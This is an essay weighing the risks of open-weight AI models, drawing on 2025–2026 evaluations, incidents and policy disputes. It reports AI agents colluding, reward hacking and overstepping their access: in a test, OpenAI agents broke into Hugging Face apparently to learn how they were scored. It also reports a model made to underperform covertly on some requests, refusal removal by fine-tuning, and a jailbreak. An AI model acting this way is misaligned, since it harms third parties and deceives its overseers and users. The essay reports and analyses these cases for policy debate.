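Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The staff imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and computer security.

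The biological training helped a good deal, but the altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally slightly better than the best existing open models. The computer security training helped little, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It usually failed for reasons not specific to security, such as using its time poorly or abandoning a promising approach.

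OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's advisory group concluded the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then published the weights.

This was a much more demanding test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and its researchers acknowledged gaps. Their training dataset was small, and better tools might have brought out more ability. They had not given rival open models the same treatment, so the comparison probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They cautioned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the "High" level, and that developers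 should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### How soon open models learn to hack

In computer security the evidence is more recent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short problems and on longer simulated attacks. In July 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

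The lower figure comes from the short problems, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. The higher one comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it relies on fewer tests. A full attempt at the attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

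AISI regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The lag might get longer. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and its results do not show when open models will match them.

Kimi K3 had not done so in July, when AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, the two institutes gave models 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The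 most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the leading models achieved for about 20 flaws and K3 for none.

An attacker can run the model repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first failure, but the simulated network had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate way in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it initial access. That ability would make break-ins easier, but it falls far short of what disabling a country would take.

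### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance favours offence when a capability that everyone receives helps attackers more than defenders. The Open Weights letter that Microsoft published argues that defenders benefit from broad access. Amodei replied in Anthropic's post of 27 July 2026 that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worried that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence, he argued, would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

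AI may help defenders design a vaccine sooner, but they still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. An attacker doesn't have to do any of this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that also found that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and suggested that AI might increase it.

Two points weaken Amodei's argument. Attacks are slow too, at least for novices, since only nine of the 153 people in the trial finished the core tasks in eight weeks. Defenders can also do much of their work in advance, by screening DNA orders or stocking protective equipment. These points don't refute his argument, because it concerns future models that are "sufficiently capable", and he wants tests to determine whether a given model is one of them.

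Anthropic would gain commercially if customers or officials distrusted open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who say that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. But Amodei asks for tests of both open and closed models and opposes a ban. Anthropic's commercial interest also doesn't affect the merit of his argument about vaccines.

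Computer security is different because defenders can often repair a flaw within days, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. AI can also find flaws for defenders, and Bengio and colleagues say that Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly helped stop criminals from exploiting one in 2025. But Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against them all, and that early polls of experts suggest offence may have the advantage in the short term. Many organisations are slow to install repairs, so a flaw may stay useful to attackers long after someone has found it.

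Supporters of openness point to Hugging Face, which turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after a closed model's safeguards hindered its investigation of the break-in. A provider's safeguards against attackers will sometimes block their victims too, but a victim that has a model's weights can use it without first convincing a provider that it isn't an attacker.

The case shows that a defender can urgently need a model it controls, but not that defenders gain more from open release than attackers, who can use GLM-5.2 just as freely. The model helped investigate the break-in but did not prevent it. A closed provider could have offered the same help if it had approved Hugging Face's security staff in advance.

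Approving users in advance would work better in biology than in computer security. Vaccine developers work for a fairly small number of companies, universities and public institutes, so a provider could identify most of them. The people who defend computer networks include staff at every hospital, school and small business, which is too many for any provider to check. Open access therefore helps defenders more in computer security than in biology, where a single successful attack could also kill far more people.

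### When the model itself is the danger

The danger discussed so far comes from people who misuse a model that obeys them. A model might also pursue something its operators never asked for and resist being stopped, which researchers call loss of control. An open release lets such a model run in many more places, and some operators will be careless while others will remove safeguards. If a faulty system had a small chance of escaping each time someone set it up, the chance of at least one escape would likewise rise with the number of setups.

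Tse and colleagues nevertheless leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Open release lets outside researchers examine the weights for faults that the developer missed or concealed. Most private operators also have far less computing power than a large company, so a faulty model running on their hardware would have fewer resources.

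The gravest known incidents of 2026 came from closed laboratories' own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

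The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against a "walled garden" approach to AI. It does show that keeping the weights private does not guarantee control. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

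But closed laboratories have the most capable models first, run the most copies and test them for dangerous abilities, so they would probably have the worst accidents regardless of how openness affects safety. The public is also more likely to hear of an accident at a famous company than of one on a private machine. Once OpenAI had identified its agents, it could act to contain them. If strangers had been running the same model from downloaded weights, no single company could have stopped every copy. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the laboratories' models.

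### Grave harm and existential harm

Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that by July 2025 the world had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, though weak. A very dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster by now, but if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, three years would still pass without one 73% of the time. We can also learn little from older models' record about abilities that only newer ones have.

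Open models can help people commit serious crimes. People have used open image models to produce child sexual abuse material, and open language models can now break into weakly defended networks in simulations. Devastation in Bostrom's sense, with more than a billion dead, is still a forecast, based on the known danger of pandemics, the rapid progress of AI and the time it takes to produce vaccines. No one has demonstrated that a released model could help someone cause such a pandemic, but this is not very reassuring, because testers could not safely demonstrate it.

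An existential catastrophe would have to be worse still. A pathogen would have to kill nearly everyone, including people in remote places and those who had time to isolate themselves, or wreck civilisation so badly that the survivors never rebuilt it. A cyberattack that cut off power for months could kill a great many people, but engineers would still know how to restore it. Loss of control could lead more directly to extinction if an AI far more capable than people turned against them, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near that capable.

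Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a certain model would add one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic that kills 15% of the world's population, or roughly 1.2 billion people. Suppose also that one in a thousand such pandemics would prevent humanity from ever recovering. The release would then add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an existential catastrophe and cause about 12 million deaths in expectation. A government that believed in the one-percentage-point increase could refuse the release on that ground alone, whatever it thought of humanity's chance of recovering.

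## Why do some hold that the existential claims are overstated?

The one-percentage-point increase in that example was an assumption, and sceptics think most forecasts of catastrophe from AI are no better supported. These sceptics agree on little else, and include two computer scientists at Princeton, a philosopher, a libertarian think tank and left-wing critics of corporate power. Their arguments don't depend on one another. Some expect AI to spread too slowly to bring sudden dominance or ruin. Others say that nobody can estimate the probabilities, that governments need firmer evidence before they restrict anything, or that talk of extinction mainly benefits the people who engage in it.

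### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed the world. As Thompson points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they do not claim that AI is boring or unimportant.

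Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describe four stages. Researchers produce a better language model, a company builds it into a product such as a code editor, a few people try it on simple jobs, and eventually everyone changes how they work. A technology affects the economy or the distribution of power mostly in the later stages, which take longest where mistakes have serious consequences.

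Most of the two researchers' evidence, as their critics quote it in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from such settings. They examined about 50 systems that predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because they could not safely learn from crashes. Even when many people adopt AI, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

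If this is right, both fears about access are exaggerated. A president who wants to replace his soldiers with machines has to buy the machines, test them and dismiss the soldiers, which gives courts and legislators years to respond. Someone who downloads a model to help them commit murder still has to do the laboratory work, while health officials have time to prepare.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies that the average user matters less than the fastest adopters. The group cites a study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to introduce it. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. The group thinks AI companies, governments and armies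 will matter most, and the companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it.

Uneven adoption could even make concentrated power more dangerous. If an army adopts AI in months and the courts take decades, slow adoption widens the gap between them. Attackers can also adopt AI faster than defenders, because a criminal can try a new tool without the board approval a hospital needs.

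The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer had adopted them. But people found and contained the problem within days, and the damage was nowhere near a takeover or a collapse, which is roughly how accidents with an ordinary technology tend to go.

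High test scores are harder to use against people who think the existential claims are overstated. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) writes that his side and forecasters of rapid progress both expect models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. Both also expect models to keep failing at some routine tasks and to be unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029. Reliable, unsupervised AI in hospitals or power stations before then would be much stronger evidence against his side's view than another record score.

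But unreliability limits helpful uses more than harmful ones. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts. A hospital could not use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, whereas an attacker who does not need to stay hidden could try again.

Some readers came to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor after the disappointing release of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told them that one product should not change anyone's mind about the long run. By that standard, one break-in should not change anyone's mind about it either.

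The underlying disagreement is about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in research to grow gradually. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but objects that this does not make AI like past technologies. The history of electricity shows how quickly people adopt a new tool, but it is weak evidence about a tool that might design its successor.

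### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a doubter:

- He can count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. But no earlier event resembles extinction by AI.
- He can calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, by working out from thousands of small impacts how often large ones should occur. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government.
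- He can offer his own judgement and point to his record.

The last method produces very different answers. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in prediction, tried to persuade one another. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
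|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

A good forecasting record would not settle the matter either, because it reveals little about how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the two answered different sets of questions, being 95% sure of telling them apart by a standard scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Roughly 100,000 should be enough if they answered the same questions, but that is still far more than anyone makes.

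Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting open models, based on such figures. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to using forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on employment, to inform policy.

Their evidence shows that the estimates are unreliable, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a forecast based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that forecast would describe current AI, and people are worried about future AI.

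Governments also cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate probabilities. If a restriction would cost $1 billion and might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it is worth the money if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects the restriction because of its cost is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that, even if nobody writes down a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people check who has predicted AI's progress well. Such checks work for nearer events but not for extinction.

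Narayanan and Kapoor also make their own forecast that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader asked beneath the essay how they could know this if nobody can estimate such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should not also do some good if it is high. They answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that people who want to take away a freedom should bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

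Their objection applies equally to the argument from concentrated power. No previous regime resembles a permanent dictatorship run by AI, and the figures Caplan and Finnveden gave for lasting totalitarianism and lock-in were guesses. If such numbers are too weak to justify a restriction, they can't show that the public must have every capable model either.

### Thorstad on exaggerated risks

In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that existential dangers are much smaller than many people in the field believe. He disputes Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from biology within a hundred years. He says most experts are deeply sceptical of this figure, though one reader criticised him for that claim. Thorstad accepts that even a 1% chance of extinction this century would be frightening.

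Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticises a common defence of existential claims. When someone says the evidence is thin, the defender replies that even a small chance is enough because so much is at stake. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures every living being for a very long time. Countless such scenarios are mutually exclusive, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who wants to give one of them a 1% chance therefore has to justify that figure.

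The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that his figures were only illustrations and that calling a claim "inconclusive" does not make its probability negligible. He is right on the second point, and Thorstad is right that the probabilities used in an expected value calculation have to come from outside it.

The arguments about access depend heavily on how likely each step toward catastrophe is. Suppose one route has five steps. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. If each has a 10% chance, the whole sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Several routes could add up to a larger total, but someone still has to estimate the steps. This applies to both the route from closed models to permanent tyranny and the route from open models to extinction.

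*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines one such step, the claim that advanced AI would try to take power from humanity. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AIs would want power strongly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

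He grants that AI can learn the wrong goal. In one experiment, an AI that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he says no known case comes close to the kind of failure the argument depends on, and many of the examples involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it had to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

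A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did serious harm to others for a minor goal when they broke into a real company, apparently to find out how their test was scored. That is still far from trying to rule humanity, and Thorstad can say the stronger claim is still unproven.

His objection doesn't apply to people who use AI to seize power or to kill. A dictator or terrorist already has the motive, and would find an obedient AI more useful than a rebellious one.

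### The demand for confident evidence

Thorstad thinks policymakers' concern about extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument. Ben Brooks makes a similar demand about open models in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). By then, OpenAI had published gpt-oss two days before its more capable closed model, GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" about future ones. Brooks feared that American companies were settling on a rule of keeping their most capable models closed and openly releasing only weaker ones.

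Brooks would permit powerful open models by default. He would restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost, for example by having banks block suspicious payments or companies screen DNA orders. He thinks licences and liability rules burden open developers much more than closed ones, because a closed developer can monitor its users and withdraw a model. He would accept rules that require developers to have outside experts test frontier models before release, share the results with government institutes, and document a release decision that accounts for foreseeable risks.

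He also argues that the size of a risk depends on its probability, the harm, and how confident we are in the estimate. Suppose a release might kill a million people. If careful measurement puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. If we know only that the chance is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and each seems equally likely, the expected loss is still 10,000. Low confidence therefore does not make the danger smaller, though it makes further research more valuable if we can still act on what we learn.

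The US government took this approach in July 2024. President Biden had asked for advice on open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the government watch for risks but leave the models then available unrestricted (NTIA, 2024). Its head, Alan Davidson, said there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and called the report more balanced, according to PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*.

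NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* found too little evidence to decide either way, though people sometimes cite it as a verdict for openness. It did not rule out restrictions on future models. Under the plan in NTIA's *Recommendations*, officials would collect evidence about each danger, set a threshold in advance, and consider intervening when a model crosses it. Possible responses include allowing the public to use a model only through a hosted service, or tightening controls on dangerous physical materials instead. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the staff and skills to do all this.

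It also warned against judging a model's danger by its size. Biden's order had referred to models with tens of billions of weights, but Meta's later Llama 3, with 8 billion, beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further in 2026, arguing that the greater risk "right now" is what government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It considers neither open nor closed models inherently better, and values open ones for their lower cost, their flexibility and the competition they create. It cites a January 2026 study in which open models achieved more than 90% of closed models' performance. But if open models are that close, they may soon gain any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model. Cato's article also wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Anthropic's Claude.

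The best reply to all these arguments is that evidence of some harms comes too late. If a released model helped cause a pandemic, that would prove the model was dangerous, but by then nobody could withdraw it. Brooks concedes that a release may be irreversible, and NTIA says restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open model.

AISI's solution was to use closed models as an early warning, and it called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Its July 2026 estimate for computer security was four to seven months. A government that needs a year to agree on a rule would have to start five to eight months before closed models showed the relevant ability. It would then be acting on a forecast, which is what the sceptics object to. Governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance what they will do if a test shows a certain ability. They would then need evidence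 of what a model can do, but not proof that somebody has used it to cause a disaster.

Brooks's 2025 claim that the best models gave attackers only "negligible advantages" also needs new evidence for each generation of models. Only eight months later, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured in computer security.

Brooks argues that a speculative pandemic cannot justify restricting open models, but he does not apply the same standard to his own warning that keeping the frontier closed could lead to "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a handful of companies. Many firms already depend on a few providers, which is good evidence for the mild version of this claim. There is much less evidence that the dependence would become permanent or turn into political rule. By Brooks's own standard, then, the warning does not show that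 restricting open models would be a catastrophe.

### Who gains from existential language?

Other critics ask what talk of the end of humanity leaves out. Truthout, a left-wing news site, examined the two open letters of July 2026 and found that they had more in common than their supporters admitted. Both assumed that AI development would continue, that public institutions would fund and adopt it, and that the technology would stay in private hands. Neither addressed who should own AI, how armies and police should use it, or whether the public may refuse it.

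The site argues that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could make a few companies indispensable, because those companies would help define the dangers and write the rules. It also criticizes the Open Weights letter, arguing that release gives the public a company's product but no share in its ownership. Release also does nothing, it says, for the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label data and review traumatic material under agreements that forbid them to talk about it. The site adds that a government agency with large databases can use an open model to monitor and classify people far more effectively than those people can use it to resist.

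Philosophers and researchers who study existential risk have made similar criticisms. Crary (2023) criticises longtermism, the view that threats to the survival of civilisation should take priority, and draws attention to the money behind it. Groups connected with effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, came to direct more than $400 million a year. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the two best-known British institutes for existential risk, in Oxford and Cambridge, called in *Democratising Risk* (2021) for a more diverse field and a more democratic way of arriving at its policy advice. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that attention to existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe.

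These critics are right to ask who benefits, but a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Fire is a real danger, for example, even though smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of it. Companies on both sides have a financial interest, which is a good reason to ask for independent tests.

The critics offer little evidence that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms. The two letters are a poor test of this, since neither contains the word "existential". Some measures also serve both concerns. Testing before release, for example, can check whether a model has weapons knowledge and whether an image model will produce child abuse material. Truthout itself takes the dangers of release seriously.

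Advocates of openness can also use existential language for their own ends. A business leader who presents the choice as one between open models and tyranny draws attention away from the power that companies have today and toward a dictatorship that may never exist. People who worry about ownership, working conditions and surveillance have reason to distrust both warnings.

Even people who take existential risk seriously have reason not to overstate it. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that predictions of the end of the world have a long and poor record, and quotes Ord's own advice: "Don't exaggerate the risks." People who come to see every warning as exaggerated may ignore one that is justified.

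### The ordinary case for openness

If the sceptics are right, openness is not the only protection against tyranny, but it still has the ordinary benefits of lower costs, competition, privacy and independent research. People can also adapt an open model to a language or profession its developer neglected. According to Brooks, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025.

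Governments can weigh these benefits against costs as they would for any other policy. Suppose a six-month delay for testing would cost businesses $2 billion in lost savings. The delay would be a good rule if it prevented $3 billion worth of fraud and break-ins, but a bad one if it prevented only $500 million worth. Officials would still have to estimate the fraud and put some value on privacy and free inquiry, but they would not need to estimate the chance of extinction.

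The benefits also vary from model to model. A doctor who wants to keep records private gains a lot from the first open model good enough for the job, and less from a slightly better one. The ordinary case for open access is therefore strongest for models whose abilities are already well understood. It is weaker for a new frontier model, where the extra benefit may be small and the dangers less familiar, unless it can do something valuable that older models cannot.

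People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still support regulating it. They may, for example, want to stop a company from publishing an image generator that makes child abuse material easy to produce. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the paper's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

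## What has happened when access to capable models was restricted?

Companies and governments have restricted access to capable models several times since 2019, so both fears can be compared with what happened. Those who kept access should have pulled further ahead of everyone else if Howard was right about licensing, and the delay should have given society time to prepare if Anderljung and colleagues were right about restraint.

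### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Over the following months it released larger versions and let a few research partners study the risks. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

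In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. It lost control of the weights about a week later, when somebody posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Programmers were soon running a small version on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to warn of spam, fraud and malware. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it.

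No known catastrophe followed the release of GPT-2 or LLaMA. This is weak evidence about current models, because neither of those earlier models could have carried out a long attack on a computer network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote that the restriction sounded necessary because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

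The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

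Repairs took much longer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75 (14%). Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more repairs, because developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained.

These figures come from the company that imposed the restriction, but they are the best evidence in any of these cases that a delay helped defenders. Mozilla's repairs protect everyone who updates Firefox, including people who never had access to the model. The benefit is smaller for software whose maintainers cannot keep up with repairs. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of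 organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

A week later the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about computer security, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners could use the same model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The public had waited nine weeks, and its access came with monitoring. Anthropic now keeps all business customers' requests to these models for 30 days to help it detect misuse, which would worry the dissidents whom Gladstein trains.

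The timing of the release is grounds for suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it said its own safeguards were strong enough. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the company had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Anthropic may have finished its tests that week. It reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one. But the company alone decided when the tests were good enough, and it had a financial reason to decide quickly.

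### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

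Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the government's ban on foreigners, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by another law firm, Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly and saw no other way to obey, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The two accounts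 are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so an order to an American company could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence.

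If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and outsiders needed the government's evidence to check Anthropic's conclusion. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that evidence. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether open-weight models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard.

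The department's legal authority was uncertain too. Commerce had long held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export, and published three opinions saying so between 2009 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the fear of foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

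On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions that the shutdown had also weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

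Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, help from its staff and a share of its computing power. The government therefore had more influence over Anthropic after the dispute than before it.

The suspension confirms one of the practical arguments for open weights. The government used a single letter to cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas nobody could have switched off copies on users' own machines. But Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5, so the case doesn't fit the usual story of a company that hoards its best model.

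### Limits on what customers may do

A provider can also sell a model to everyone while withholding some of its abilities. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the 319-page safety document that accompanied Fable 5. Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The model would still answer, but less well than it could, and the user would not be told.

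Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help the people most willing to break that rule. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share is small partly because few people do such work, so it is a poor measure of the limit's effect on competition.

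Researchers protested within hours. Jeremy Howard wrote that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. As a result, he argued, AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He had warned in 2023 of such a widening lead. The limit might have been easier to defend as a way to slow a dangerous race if Anthropic had also applied it to itself.

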